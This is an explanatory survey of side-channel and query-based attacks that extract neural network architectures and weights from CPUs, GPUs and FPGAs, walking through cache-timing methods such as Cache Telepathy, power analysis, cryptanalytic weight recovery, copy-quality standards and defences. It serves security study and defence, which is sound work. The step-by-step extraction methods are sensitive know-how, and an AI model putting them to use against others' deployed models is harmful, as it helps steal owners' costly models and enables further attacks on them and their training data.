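# Side-channel attacks that extract machine learning models from CPUs and GPUs, and how they compare with attacks on FPGAs

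## How neural networks run on CPUs, GPUs and FPGAs, and how hardware leaks

In a side-channel attack on a machine learning model, an attacker infers facts about the model by observing the hardware that runs it. Running time, cache use, power consumption and radio emissions all vary with what the hardware is computing. By recording these variations, the attacker can sometimes infer the model's design, the numbers set during training, or its users' inputs. The technique comes from cryptography, where researchers have used it to recover secret keys since the 1990s. Researchers began applying it to neural networks around 2018.

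Owners guard their models partly because of what they cost. In an overview for Computer Architecture Today, the security researcher Adnan Siraj Rakin puts the cost of OpenAI's GPT-4 at more than $100 million. He adds that someone who knows a model's design and learned weights can much more easily fool it or find out what data it was trained on.

Most published attacks target three kinds of chip. The central processing unit (CPU) is the general-purpose processor in every computer, the graphics processing unit (GPU) is built to do the same arithmetic on many numbers at once, and the field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip whose circuits the user can rearrange. FPGA papers from around 2021 commonly remarked that researchers had already explored such attacks on CPUs and GPUs, but much less on FPGAs. Whether that was fair depends largely on how each chip computes and who can observe it.

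### Layers, weights and architecture

A neural network is a series of layers. Each layer takes in an array of numbers, transforms it and hands the result to a later layer, until the last one produces an answer such as "dog". In a fully connected layer, every output is a weighted sum of all the inputs plus a constant. With three inputs x₁, x₂ and x₃, one output is

c = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + x₃w₃ + b

where the w's are weights and b is a bias. Training consists of adjusting these numbers until the network does its task well. The word "weights" will cover the biases too, and "parameters" means the same thing. Running the finished network on new input is called inference, and it is what most of the attacks observe.

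After computing its weighted sums, a layer applies an activation function, a simple non-linear operation, to each one. The most common, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero, while the sigmoid maps every value into the range from 0 to 1. Without this step, any number of layers would be equivalent to a single weighted sum.

A network's architecture is the types, order, sizes and connections of its layers. *Cache Telepathy* (Yan, Fletcher and Torrellas, 2018), which describes an early attack on networks running on CPUs, also counts each layer's activation function. The definition includes connections because some networks are not simple chains. In the ResNet family of image classifiers, for example, shortcuts add one layer's output to a later layer's output.

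Image networks rely on convolutional layers, whose weights are grouped into small blocks called filters. Each filter slides across the input and computes one weighted sum at every position. The input usually has several channels (red, green and blue in a photograph, more abstract features deeper in the network), and each filter spans all of them and produces one output channel. The stride is how many positions the filter moves at each step, and padding is a border of zeros that keeps the output from shrinking. Pooling layers, which have no weights, shrink the image between convolutions.

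### How a convolution becomes one matrix multiplication

Software usually computes a convolution by rearranging the whole layer into one general matrix multiplication, or GEMM, and very little software slides a filter across the input. NVIDIA's *Matrix Multiplication Background User's Guide* calls GEMMs a fundamental building block of fully connected, recurrent and convolutional layers. ResNet-50, for example, has a stage that works on images of 56×56 positions and includes convolutions with 64 filters of 3×3, according to the layer table in *Towards Image Understanding from Deep Compression without Decoding* (2018). Suppose the input has 64 channels, the stride is 1 and the padding is one row of zeros on each side.

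The output then has the same height and width as the input. *cuDNN* (Chetlur, Woolley and colleagues, 2014), the paper that introduced NVIDIA's library of neural network routines, gives the output height as (H − R + 1 + 2p)/u, rounded up, where H is the input height, R the filter height, p the padding and u the stride. Here the output height is (56 − 3 + 1 + 2)/1 = 56.

A single output value is the sum of 3×3×64 = 576 products, one for each weight in the filter. The layer needs such a sum at 56×56 = 3136 positions. Write the 576 input values that lie under the filter at each position as one row, and the rows form a matrix of 3136×576. Write the 576 weights of each filter as one column, and the 64 filters form a matrix of 576×64. The layer is now

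(3136×576) · (576×64) = (3136×64)

with a row of results for each position and a column for each output channel. The multiplication takes about 115.6 million multiply-and-add steps and uses 36,864 weights. Some libraries put the filters first and multiply 64×576 by 576×3136, but the same three numbers appear.

An attacker who learns only that a convolutional layer's matrix multiplication has dimensions 3136, 576 and 64 can infer that the layer has 64 filters and, if the image is square, an output 56 positions wide. The 576 is the number of input channels times the area of the filter. Eight square filters would fit it, from 1×1 over 576 channels to 24×24 over one channel. The number of filters in the previous layer, here 64, gives the number of input channels, so the filter's area is 576/64 = 9 and the filter is 3×3. Yan and colleagues describe this mapping for whole networks. Comparing one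 layer's output size with the next layer's input size also reveals padding, and roughly how much any pooling or stride has reduced the image. Matrix sizes don't reveal the weights' values, though, and the activation function isn't part of the multiplication, so an attacker has to find it some other way.

The large input matrix in the example holds up to nine copies of each of about 200,000 input values, for a total of 1.8 million entries. Writing it all to memory would be wasteful, so Chetlur and colleagues formed pieces of it in fast on-chip memory only as the multiplication needed them. NVIDIA's *Convolutional Layers User's Guide* describes the same approach, called implicit GEMM, in which the full matrices never exist in memory. Their dimensions still determine how much work the chip does and in what order. The method remains in use, and Triton's *TMA im2col mode and Convolution via Implicit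 GEMM* explains it for NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell chips. Libraries also offer alternatives such as Fourier and Winograd transforms, which convert the data into a form where the arithmetic is simpler, so an attacker who assumes GEMM has to check that the victim's library uses it.

### The same work on three kinds of chip

A CPU has a modest number of powerful cores, each running its own stream of instructions. Main memory is slow, so every core keeps recently used data in small, fast caches. In *FLUSH+RELOAD*, Yarom and Falkner (2014) attacked an Intel Core i5-3470, which has four cores. Each core has its own 64 kilobytes of first-level cache and 256 kilobytes of second-level cache, and all four share a last-level cache of 6 megabytes. Yarom and Falkner timed loads at about 44 clock cycles from the first-level cache and mostly 270 to 290 from main memory, a difference large enough for any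 program to measure. One program's activity changes what the shared cache holds, which makes loads by other programs on the same processor faster or slower.

Programs on a CPU also share code. Most developers use a library such as OpenBLAS or Intel's MKL for matrix multiplication instead of writing their own. To save memory, the operating system keeps a single copy of the library's code, which every program using the library can read but not change. One program can still detect, through the cache, that another has just used a particular part of that code. The library splits large matrices into blocks that fit the cache and loops over them, so the number of passes depends on the sizes of the matrices. Yan and colleagues exploited this link by cache probing, which means timing their own memory accesses to detect the victim's. In the software they studied, a convolutional layer processes a batch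 of several images with one multiplication per image, while a fully connected layer uses one multiplication for the whole batch, which helps to tell the two apart.

According to NVIDIA's *Programming Model*, an application always starts on the CPU, copies data into the GPU's own memory over a link such as PCIe or NVLink, and then launches kernels on the GPU. A kernel is a program that the GPU runs in many parallel threads, often millions. A neural network layer typically becomes one kernel or a few, and the CPU launches them in layer order. The launches, the pauses between them and the traffic on the link therefore follow the network's architecture quite closely.

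A GPU divides its threads among tens or hundreds of units called streaming multiprocessors. Each has its own first-level cache, and all of them share a larger second-level cache, so two programs on one GPU can disturb each other's timings much as they can on a CPU. A layer's running time also depends on its size, and sometimes increases in steps. In one of NVIDIA's examples, on a GPU with 108 multiprocessors, a convolution on a batch of 54 inputs splits into 216 tiles of output, which divide evenly among the multiprocessors. A batch of 55 makes 220 tiles, and the last four need an extra round, so efficiency drops sharply. NVIDIA gives this example as performance advice, but an observer who can time the computation precisely can also use the effect to learn something about sizes.

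An FPGA computes with a circuit that the user configures, rather than by running a program in the ordinary sense. The chip contains small logic cells, multipliers, blocks of memory and switchable wiring, and the user loads a configuration file, the bitstream, that connects them. For neural networks, the circuit is usually an accelerator, an array of multipliers fed from on-chip buffers that fetch weights and intermediate results from memory outside the chip. Some designers build the circuit around a single network, while others load a general accelerator that can run many. *SoK*, a survey of physical attacks on neural networks (Horváth, Lauret and colleagues, 2024), attributes the FPGA's popularity for inference to its low latency and flexibility. Designers commonly shrink the weights to 8-bit integers, or even to single bits, to make the network fit.

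If several users occupy parts of one FPGA at the same time, an arrangement called multi-tenancy, their circuits draw current from the same power distribution network even if they have no data connection. When one user's multipliers all switch at once, the supply voltage dips briefly, including at other users' circuits. *Hacking the Fabric* (2024), a paper on deliberately causing faults, cites a demonstration in which power-hungry circuits on less than 12% of the chip's logic cells made the voltage fluctuate excessively, and treats this as a danger to other tenants.

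An FPGA tenant can eavesdrop by building a voltage sensor from ordinary logic cells. The sensor is most often a time-to-digital converter (TDC), which detects voltage changes through their effect on signal delay. CPUs and GPUs also have power supply networks, but their users cannot add circuits to them and have to rely on sensors the manufacturer provides.

### What a side channel is

The modern study of these leaks began with timing. In *Announce*, a message to a mailing list, Kocher (1995) reported that an attacker could find secret keys by measuring how long a system took to process messages. The full paper, *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems*, explains how this works. A common method of raising a number to a secret power goes through the exponent bit by bit and performs an extra multiplication only when the bit is 1. The time this multiplication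 takes varies with the message, so an attacker who knows the messages can guess a bit, predict the extra time for each message, and check whether the predictions account for some of the variation in the measured totals. In Kocher's test on a 120 MHz Pentium, this comparison favoured the correct guess in 2168 of 2450 trials, each using 250 timings.

Power analysis came next. Kocher (1998) announced that he and his collaborators had tried it on a large number of smart cards and found every one vulnerable. *Differential Power Analysis*, by Kocher, Jaffe and Jun, attributes the leak to transistors, which consume power and emit radiation when charge moves on or off their gates. The researchers measured the current through a small resistor in the supply line. A trace is a recording of these measurements over time; sampling a one-millisecond operation five million times a second gives a trace of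 5000 points. A single trace from a smart card clearly showed the 16 rounds of the DES cipher. The values being processed had a much fainter effect, often smaller than the noise, so the researchers had to combine many traces statistically to recover the key.

Both observations carry over to neural networks. Layers, like cipher rounds, can show up as a visible pattern in one trace, but recovering weights usually requires correlation analysis, in which the attacker tests guesses for a secret value against many traces. The single convolutional layer worked out above has 36,864 weights, or nearly 1.2 million bits at 32 bits each, compared with 56 bits for a DES key. However, an attacker can often use approximate weights, whereas a key must be recovered exactly.

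Kelsey, Schneier and colleagues generalized the idea of a side-channel attack in *Side Channel Cryptanalysis of Product Ciphers*. A cipher is both a mathematical function and a concrete implementation, and a side-channel attack uses extra information that leaks from the implementation. The same is true of a neural network, so two chips can compute identical outputs from identical weights and leak quite different information. In *Systematic Classification of Side-Channel Attacks*, Spreitzer, Moonsamy and colleagues (2016) exclude attacks that exploit a software bug to read the victim's memory directly, because the secret then arrives through the main channel.

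Of the several ways surveys classify side channels, the most useful for comparing platforms is by how the attacker reads the signal. Software can read some channels without extra equipment, such as elapsed time, the state of a cache, or a processor's built-in activity and power counters. Other channels require an instrument, such as a probe on the supply line or an antenna and receiver. Power can be measured either way, with an oscilloscope or by a program with access to a counter. On a shared FPGA, a tenant can also measure power with their own sensor circuit, without physical access to the board.

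### Where the attacker stands

The weakest attacker is a user who can only send queries. This user sees the model's answers and can time them over the network, but cannot observe the chip directly. Copying a model from its answers alone is a separate line of research. It is a side-channel attack only if the user also uses other information, such as how long the answers take to arrive.

A co-located attacker runs a program on the same physical machine as the victim, or a circuit on the same FPGA. On a CPU, the attacker need not have special privileges. Yarom and Falkner's attack required only the ability to run ordinary software on the machine, or in a virtual machine on the same host. In 2018, Yan and colleagues considered co-location realistic because cloud services such as Amazon SageMaker let customers upload their own code, which a scheduler might place on the same machine as a victim's.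 Co-location is less realistic on FPGAs because Amazon's F1 and F2 cloud machines give each FPGA to a single tenant. *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs* (2026) acknowledges that the sharing its attack needs is not yet available there.

Many papers call co-located attackers "remote". Spreitzer and colleagues use the word for any attacker who relies only on software running on the target device, and Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi (2025), in *Securing Deep Learning Hardware*, contrast remote attacks with those that need direct access to the hardware. A "remote" attacker in this sense may still need to share the victim's chip, so an internet connection alone may not be enough.

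An attacker with an antenna needs no account on the machine, but must get close enough to pick up its emissions. The distance depends on the chip, its casing and the equipment. Many of the experiments place a small probe within millimetres of the chip, which in practice means having physical possession of the device.

An attacker with physical access to the device has the most freedom. They can put a resistor in the supply line, remove a cover, choose the best spot for a probe and repeat a measurement thousands of times. Horváth and colleagues give the example of a hospital employee who fixes a probe to a portable ultrasound machine to steal the model inside, and they point out that a cloud provider also has physical access to the hardware its customers use. The threat model in their survey also assumes that the victim's device has no countermeasures and that the attacker has an identical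 device to practise on.

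## What counts as extracting a model

Researchers use "model extraction" for results as different as guessing which of two well-known networks is running and copying every weight of a private one. An attack on one chip can therefore look stronger than an attack on another only because its goal was easier.

### Inputs, architecture and weights

Horváth and colleagues sorted the published physical side-channel attacks by whether they recover a network's inputs, its architecture or its weights. Every attack on weights in their survey requires the attacker to know the architecture. Four of the attacks in their table recover it first, and seven assume the attacker already knows it.

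To predict the leakage for a guessed weight in correlation analysis, the attacker has to know which input the chip multiplies by that weight and what it has already added to the running sum. Both depend on the architecture. The second layer's inputs are the first layer's outputs, so an attacker who gets the first layer wrong will also make wrong predictions about the second layer's leakage.

Recovering inputs depends less on the other two. Horváth and colleagues recovered some attributes of an input without knowing anything about the network processing it.

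### Four standards for a copy

*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) sets out four standards for judging a copied model. Below, O is the victim's model, Ô is the copy, and O(x) is the victim's output for an input x.

The strictest standard is exact extraction:

Ô = O, with the same architecture and identical weights

Jagielski and colleagues call recovering a network's exact weights a strawman, because an attacker who sees only inputs and outputs cannot do it for a network with ReLU activations. Many different sets of weights compute the same function. Suppose one neuron computes ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5) and the next layer multiplies the result by 3. If we multiply the neuron's weights and bias by ten, to get 20, −10 and 5, and replace the 3 with 0.3, the network gives the same output for every input. Reordering the neurons within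 a layer doesn't change the output either. A side-channel attacker can in principle do better, because a chip that computes with 20 can leak differently from one that computes with 2.

Functional equivalence requires only that the two models always give the same output:

Ô(x) = O(x) for every possible input x

Computers round their results, so researchers usually accept a small error. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, call two models (ε, δ)-functionally equivalent on a set of inputs S if

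Pr[ |Ô(x) − O(x)| < ε ] ≥ 1 − δ, for x drawn from S

The extracted model's outputs must differ from the original's by less than ε on all but a fraction δ of the inputs. This is hard to verify even for someone who has both models. Jagielski and colleagues proved that testing two networks for exact functional equivalence is NP-hard, so there is no known efficient test that works for every pair.

Fidelity is a weaker standard that concerns only the inputs the attacker cares about. It is usually the share of those inputs on which the two models choose the same label:

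fidelity = Pr[ argmax Ô(x) = argmax O(x) ], for x drawn from a distribution D

Here argmax means the label with the highest score. Task accuracy drops the comparison with the victim and asks only whether the copy is right:

accuracy = Pr[ argmax Ô(x) = y ], for x drawn from D with correct label y

A more accurate copy can have lower fidelity. If the victim labels 900 of 1000 images correctly, a copy that labels all 1000 correctly has 100% accuracy but only 90% fidelity, while a copy with perfect fidelity repeats all 100 mistakes. According to Jagielski and colleagues, a thief who wants a working product cares about accuracy, while an attacker who wants to study the copy in order to fool the original, or to find out whose data trained it, needs fidelity.

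A fidelity figure means little unless the reader knows which inputs were used to measure it. Jagielski and colleagues trained copies of a clothing classifier on the victim's outputs, giving the attacker the exact training set and settings. The copies agreed with the victim on 93.4% of ordinary test images, but on only 67.1% of images altered to cause mistakes and 60.2% of random noise. Holding the random choices in training constant raised agreement on test images only to 93.7%, because GPU arithmetic varies slightly from run to run. The classifier's accuracy was about 90%, so two independently trained models would have agreed on most test images anyway.

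An attacker who recovers only an architecture meets none of the four standards. They still have to train the network, and the quality of the result depends heavily on their data. Attacks on weights can aim at any of the four. In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) found that an approximate working copy takes orders of magnitude fewer traces than an exact one.

### Identification and reconstruction

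Attacks on architecture also vary in difficulty. In identification, the attacker has a list of known networks and decides which one is running. In reconstruction, the attacker works out the layers of a network that may not be on any list. Of the 12 attacks in Horváth and colleagues' table that target only the architecture, five rank known candidates and seven recover details such as the types and number of layers.

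High accuracy in identifying a network from a known set proves less than it seems, partly because the attacker has so little to find out. Choosing among ten networks takes about 3.3 bits of information, and a random guess is right 10% of the time. By contrast, an attacker who knows only that a network has ten layers, each with one of four filter sizes and one of five filter counts, needs about 43 bits to choose among 20¹⁰ (about 10 trillion) possibilities.

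A classifier can also identify a network correctly without learning anything about its individual layers. If the listed networks have different total running times, those times may be enough to tell them apart. The same classifier will match a network that isn't on the list to one that is, unless it has a "none of these" option. An experiment that tests only listed networks can't reveal this problem.

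Tian, Moini and colleagues (2021) combine identification with a step towards reconstruction in *Remote Power Attacks on the Versatile Tensor Accelerator in Multi-Tenant FPGAs*. They recorded voltage traces while an FPGA accelerator ran two published networks, ResNet-18 and MobileNet, and the traces differed clearly enough to tell the two apart. They also estimated the dimensions of individual matrix multiplications from the peaks in the traces, but they didn't rebuild an unknown network layer by layer.

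An attack can reconstruct individual layers accurately and still get the whole architecture wrong in most attempts. If it gets each layer right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get all the layers of a 50-layer network right only about 8% of the time.

### Extraction by queries alone

Like some other papers, Tian and colleagues' paper opens by contrasting FPGAs with CPUs and GPUs, which are better explored. Their GPU example is Leaky DNN, which uses a side channel on a shared GPU. Their CPU example is *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), by Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, who used only the interface through which customers send inputs and receive answers. This attack would work equally well if the model ran on a GPU or an FPGA, so it isn't evidence that CPUs leak. Later in the paper, Tian and colleagues describe it as a software attack that abuses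 APIs. They could instead have cited Yan and colleagues' cache attack, described in 2018, which uses a CPU side channel.

In the simplest case, an attacker can extract a linear model from its answers alone. With d inputs, the model has d weights and one bias, so d + 1 well-chosen queries give enough equations to solve for all of them. According to Carlini and colleagues, Tramèr's group was the first to study this kind of extraction, for completely linear models.

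For larger models, an attacker can train a copy using the victim model's outputs as labels. Jagielski and colleagues did this with a classifier of house-number photographs that was 97.36% accurate. They trained a copy that was 95.82% accurate, using a large set of unlabelled images and the victim model's outputs for only 250 of them.

Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov instead calculated the weights directly. A ReLU network is piecewise linear: its output changes at a constant rate as the input moves in a straight line, until some neuron switches between zero and a positive value. An input at which a neuron is just about to switch is called a critical point. To detect one, the attacker moves a small step ε in a direction Δ and the same step back, and computes

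[ f(x + εΔ) + f(x − εΔ) − 2f(x) ] / ε

This is zero away from critical points. At a critical point of a first-layer neuron with weight vector a, it equals g·|a·Δ|, where g does not depend on the direction. Repeating the measurement in many directions gives the neuron's weights up to a common factor. The attacker then determines the sign of that factor, removes the finished layer from the problem and moves on to the next one.

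Carlini and colleagues copied a network of 100,480 weights using about 3 million queries and less than an hour of computing. The copy's outputs were within 2⁻²⁵ of the original's on every input. The researchers needed to know the architecture, choose arbitrary inputs and see complete outputs from a model running in 64-bit arithmetic. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini and another group used a different query method on OpenAI's commercial language models Ada and Babbage. They recovered only the final projection layer of each model, up to symmetries, for less than $20 in queries.

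Many services return only a label, without scores. For this "hard-label" setting, *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that follows the boundary between two labels. The boundary is flat until a neuron switches, so each bend marks a critical point. *A Divide-and-Conquer Strategy for Hard-Label Extraction of Deep Neural Networks* (Coqueret, Carbone and colleagues, 2024) reports that this attack recovered the four hidden layers of a fully connected image classifier with 935,370 weights, but not its last layer. *Extracting Some Layers of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Canales-Martínez and Santos, 2025) later gave a method for the last layer.

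Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, showed that the number of queries the hard-label method needs can grow exponentially with the network's depth when some neurons hardly ever switch. Coqueret and colleagues found that a max-pooling layer, which keeps only the largest of several values, can hide the bends altogether. The test networks also remain small. For example, *Normal Alignment* (2026), which improves one step of the method, uses photographs shrunk to 8×8 pixels.

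Nearly all of this work assumes a known architecture, but *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) removed that requirement for fully connected ReLU networks whose raw outputs the attacker can see. The attacker guesses that a layer has one neuron, runs part of the weight extraction, and increases the guess until the results fit. To test a guess, the attacker can construct two inputs, one of which should produce exactly the same output as a known critical point. If the guess is too small, neither does, because the missing neurons disturb both outputs. For a digit classifier with 784 inputs and two hidden layers of 64 neurons, the faster version of the attack took about 8 million queries and 44 minutes. Weights still require the architecture, as Horváth and colleagues' rule states, but an attacker doesn't always have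 to find it in a separate step beforehand.

### Borderline cases

Some attacks depend on the hardware without using a side channel in the strict sense. LeftoverLocals let one program read data that another had left in a GPU's memory, and Spreitzer and colleagues exclude such direct reads from side-channel attacks. DeepSteal relies on bit flips that the attacker induces in memory, and it recovers only some bits of each weight. Horváth and colleagues define side-channel attacks as passive and classify deliberately induced errors as fault attacks. A comparison of chips still has to include both attacks, because whether they work depends on the chip and its memory.

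Coqueret and colleagues combined queries with a side channel to attack a model on a microcontroller with an ARM Cortex-M7 processor, a small CPU of the kind built into appliances. They assumed the attacker knew the model's architecture, and they used an electromagnetic probe to detect whether a chosen neuron was active. These measurements remove the main difficulty of the hard-label setting, because they show when a neuron switches even if the label stays the same.

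The attack starts with two inputs for which the neuron is in different states. The attacker tests the midpoint between them, keeps the half of the line that contains the critical point, where the neuron switches state, and repeats until they have located that point closely enough. With enough critical points, the attacker can find the neuron's weights by solving a system of linear equations. The attacker doesn't need a practice device, because a clustering algorithm sorts the traces into two groups without labelled examples. The method also works on convolutional layers, and it can handle pooling layers because they apply a known operation to values the attacker has already worked out.

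The copies had fidelities of 99.5% for a tiny network with 2,059 weights, 97.2% for the 935,370-weight classifier, 93.2% for a network with 1.7 million weights, and 88.4% for a shortened MobileNet with 5,234 weights. Most of the loss in fidelity came from the last layer, which has no ReLU, so the researchers had to train it from labels. When they gave the MobileNet copy the true last layer, its fidelity rose to 99.56%. A model trained directly on the same queries reached only 21.1%.

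However, these results assume that the probe is always correct. In real measurements on 12 neurons, a single trace gave the right reading 85.9% of the time. Finding one critical point takes about 40 readings, and if their errors are independent, the chance that all 40 are correct is about 0.2%. Taking a majority vote over 13 traces would raise the accuracy of each reading above 99.9%, but would require 13 times as many traces. The fidelity figures are therefore an upper limit, and Coqueret and colleagues did not demonstrate a complete extraction from real measurements. The method still counts as a side-channel attack, because the attacker could not find the critical points this way without the probe.

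### Whether an architecture is worth stealing

Many attacks on CPUs and GPUs recover only the model's architecture. Their importance depends on how valuable an architecture is without its weights.

Horváth and colleagues point out that many leading models are closed, and that companies often keep their exact designs secret. Jagielski and colleagues say that the search for the best architecture, training algorithm and settings often costs more than training the final model, and they cite a model for which a single training run cost $61,000. Someone who copies the design avoids only part of that search, because observing a finished model at work doesn't reveal how its owner trained it.

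Knowing a model's architecture also helps with further attacks. Attacks on weights through physical side channels depend on it, as did nearly all query attacks before Shen and colleagues. It can also improve copies trained on the victim's answers. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites earlier work in which knowing the architecture raised fidelity, although such attacks can often work without it. *A Review of Confidentiality Threats Against Embedded Neural Network Models* (Joud, Moëllic and colleagues, 2021) notes that a copied model also makes it easier to attack the original and its training data. Those gains come mainly from having the weights, so the architecture contributes only as a first step.

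The main objection is that many owners use architectures that aren't secret. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov wrote in 2020 that a few architectures account for most deployed models. Qaiss and colleagues assume a known architecture on the grounds that architectures are often public or easy to infer. Papers on architecture attacks thus tend to stress that architectures are secret, while papers on weight attacks tend to stress that they aren't. Whether an architecture is secret depends on the model.

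If a company uses an unmodified ResNet-50, identifying it steals no design, but it is enough to tell an attacker which public network to assume when going after the weights. The argument from secrecy and cost applies to designs that companies have developed or changed themselves. Horváth and colleagues say that closed models are usually modified versions of common architectures, so the modifications are the secret. An attack that can only match a trace to the nearest published network would miss those modifications, so stealing them requires reconstruction.

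## Shared caches and power counters on CPUs

Most attacks on CPUs use an ordinary program running on the same processor as the victim's neural network. The program needs no measuring equipment. It can time its accesses to the cache it shares with the victim or, on some systems, read the processor's record of its energy use. The cache attacks came first, and they try to recover the network's architecture.

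### Timing a shared cache

A cache holds memory in small pieces called lines, usually 64 bytes each. In Flush+Reload, the method Yarom and Falkner described in 2014, the attacker and the victim share one copy of some code, such as a matrix library. The attacker removes a line of that code from the cache, waits a moment, then reads the line and times the read. The read is fast if the victim ran that code during the wait, because this brought the line back into the cache, and slow otherwise. By repeating this many thousands of times, the attacker records when the victim used that piece of code.

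Prime+Probe works without shared memory. Each memory address can go into only one small group of cache slots, called a set. The attacker fills a set with their own data, waits, and reads the data again. If the victim has meanwhile used memory that belongs in the same set, some of the attacker's data is no longer in the cache and the reads take longer.

This signal is less specific, because any address that belongs in the set can cause it. It is also noisier. Yan and colleagues found that noise could fill many measurements in a row, because the processor doesn't always evict the line the attacker expects. They still consider Prime+Probe more practical, because Flush+Reload between customers depends on a memory-saving feature that merges different customers' identical pages, and most cloud providers have turned that feature off.

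Neither method reveals the values of a network's weights, because a processor runs the same instructions and reads the same addresses whether it multiplies by 0.3 or by 0.7. *A Survey on Side-Channel-based Reverse Engineering Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Zuzak and colleagues, 2022) concludes for this reason that shared caches leak a network's structure but not its weights. Mohammadi and colleagues write that cache attacks on CPUs have recovered both architecture and parameters, but neither of the two attacks they cite, Cache Telepathy and DeepCache, recovers weights.

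### Counting blocks in Cache Telepathy

Cache Telepathy, the attack by Yan and colleagues, counts the passes that a matrix library makes over its blocks, one block per pass, and works out the sizes of the multiplications from them. The block sizes of an open-source library such as OpenBLAS are constants in its published code. If the blocks have P rows and the attacker counts n passes, the number of rows lies between

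(n − 1)P + 1 and nP

The convolutional layer in the earlier example has an input matrix with 3136 rows, one for each position in a 56×56 image. With an illustrative block size of 100 rows, the library makes 32 passes, because 31 would cover only 3100 rows. An attacker who counts 32 passes knows that the matrix has between 3101 and 3200 rows. If the image is square, the number of rows must be a perfect square, and the only one in that range is 56² = 3136.

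Real blocks are often larger. On the machine Yan and colleagues used, OpenBLAS cut this dimension into blocks of 512 for double-precision numbers. Seven passes would then mean between 3073 and 3584 rows. That range contains four perfect squares, so the image could be 56, 57, 58 or 59 positions wide.

Timing narrows the range. When the rows don't divide evenly, OpenBLAS makes the last two blocks equal in size, so that it doesn't finish with one very small block. With blocks of 100, the 3136 rows become 30 full blocks and two blocks of 68. The time a pass takes is roughly proportional to the size of its block, so the last pass takes about 68% as long as a full one, and the attacker can calculate

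30 × 100 + 2 × 0.68 × 100 = 3136

The other two dimensions have their own loops. In the example, one dimension is the 576 input values under a filter, which OpenBLAS would split into blocks of 256 on the same machine. The other is the 64 filters. OpenBLAS copies the filter matrix in strips of 24 columns, so an attacker can estimate the number of filters much more precisely. Three strips mean there are between 49 and 72 filters, and Yan and colleagues assume that designers choose multiples of 64, which leaves only 64.

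The instructions that start each loop are too close together in memory for a cache attack to tell them apart. Yan and colleagues instead monitored two routines that copy blocks into a buffer, checking one cache line of each every 2,000 clock cycles. The library calls these routines in a characteristic order. In one trace, it called the first routine once, the second eleven times and the first twice more. From this sequence, the researchers could work out the number of passes in two of the loops.

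The timing step fails when a dimension is no more than twice the block size, because there is then no full block to compare with. For one ResNet-50 layer with 784 positions, the attack found only a range, from 524 to 1536. For the previous layer, it had measured 3072 positions, about 2% below the true 3136. Pooling or a stride divides the number of positions by a perfect square, and four is the only perfect square that brings 3072 into the range. The attacker can therefore infer that the network uses either pooling of width 2 or a stride of 2, but can't tell which.

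An attacker can detect shortcuts between layers from longer pauses between multiplications, because adding one layer's output to another's takes extra time. The two outputs must have the same dimensions, which narrows down where the shortcut could have started. This worked in the early parts of ResNet-50, but the later layers are so small that the extra time was too short to detect. Library calls can also reveal the activation function, since a sigmoid typically calls the system's mathematical library and ReLU does not.

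### How far the candidates shrank

The victim and the attacker ran as separate processes on different cores of a four-core Intel Xeon workstation, under the same operating system. Each network used a single thread. Yan and colleagues did not test the attack across virtual machines or on a busy cloud server. They argue, however, that it should work on other platforms, where researchers had already demonstrated both cache methods.

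Cache Telepathy measured success by how many architectures still fitted the observations. Before the attack, it considered 32 possible filter counts and 11 filter sizes for each convolutional layer, or 352 combinations. VGG-16 is a simple chain of layers, and the paper counts five distinct types among them, which gives 352⁵, or about 5.4 trillion, candidates. ResNet-50 has far more candidates because of its shortcut connections.

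| Network | Before the attack | OpenBLAS, either method | MKL, Flush+Reload | MKL, Prime+Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 5.4 × 10¹² | 16 | 64 | 1,936 |
| ResNet-50 | 6 × 10⁴⁶ | 512 | 6,144 | 5.7 × 10¹⁵ |

The starting numbers of candidates are not very informative, because they depend on what one chooses to count. In the 2018 version of their paper, Yan and colleagues counted all 16 layers of VGG-16 and started from more than 10³⁵ candidates, but they ended with the same 16 candidates. The number remaining is what matters to an attacker, who has to train and test each one. Yan and colleagues estimated that this would cost about $2,000 for 16 candidates, $74,000 for 512 and $884,000 for 6,144, at two GPU days per network and $3 an hour.

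No attacker could test 5.7 × 10¹⁵ candidates. Intel's MKL library handles small matrices in a single loop without the copying step, and Prime+Probe could extract nothing useful from that code. With Prime+Probe, which Yan and colleagues call the more practical method, the attack therefore worked well on ResNet-50 with one library but failed with MKL.

Cache Telepathy counts as reconstruction because the attacker doesn't need a list of known networks. However, it produces a shortlist, not a single answer, and it assumes square filters and round filter counts. The final shortlist sizes also cover only the distinct layers or modules of each network. In a network with no repeated parts, the remaining ambiguities would multiply, making the shortlist longer.

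### What protection would cost

A library could avoid the leak by not splitting matrices into blocks, but Yan and colleagues rule this out because large multiplications would become too slow. Simplifying the blocking makes the attack only slightly harder. Telepathic Headache, a defence by Chabanne and colleagues, randomises the order of the computation instead. According to Liu, Zuzak and colleagues, this increases the number of candidates exponentially, but it protects only against attacks that exploit GEMM.

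Another approach is to make the library's access pattern depend less on the layer. If the library padded every matrix to a whole number of blocks, the last two passes would no longer reveal the remainder. In the example with blocks of 512, this would mean processing 3584 rows instead of 3136, or 14% more work, and the attacker would still see seven passes. To hide the number of passes as well, the library would have to give every layer as many passes as the largest one, which would add a great deal of computation in a network whose layers differ greatly in size.

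Partitioning the cache is a more general defense. Intel's Cache Allocation Technology reserves parts of the last-level cache for particular programs, so that one program can't evict another's data. Each program then has less cache, so the matrix library has to use smaller blocks. Yan and colleagues expected this to slow the library somewhat but thought the trade-off was probably good. Giving each customer a whole server would also work but would reduce throughput considerably. Turning off page merging uses more memory and stops only Flush+Reload.

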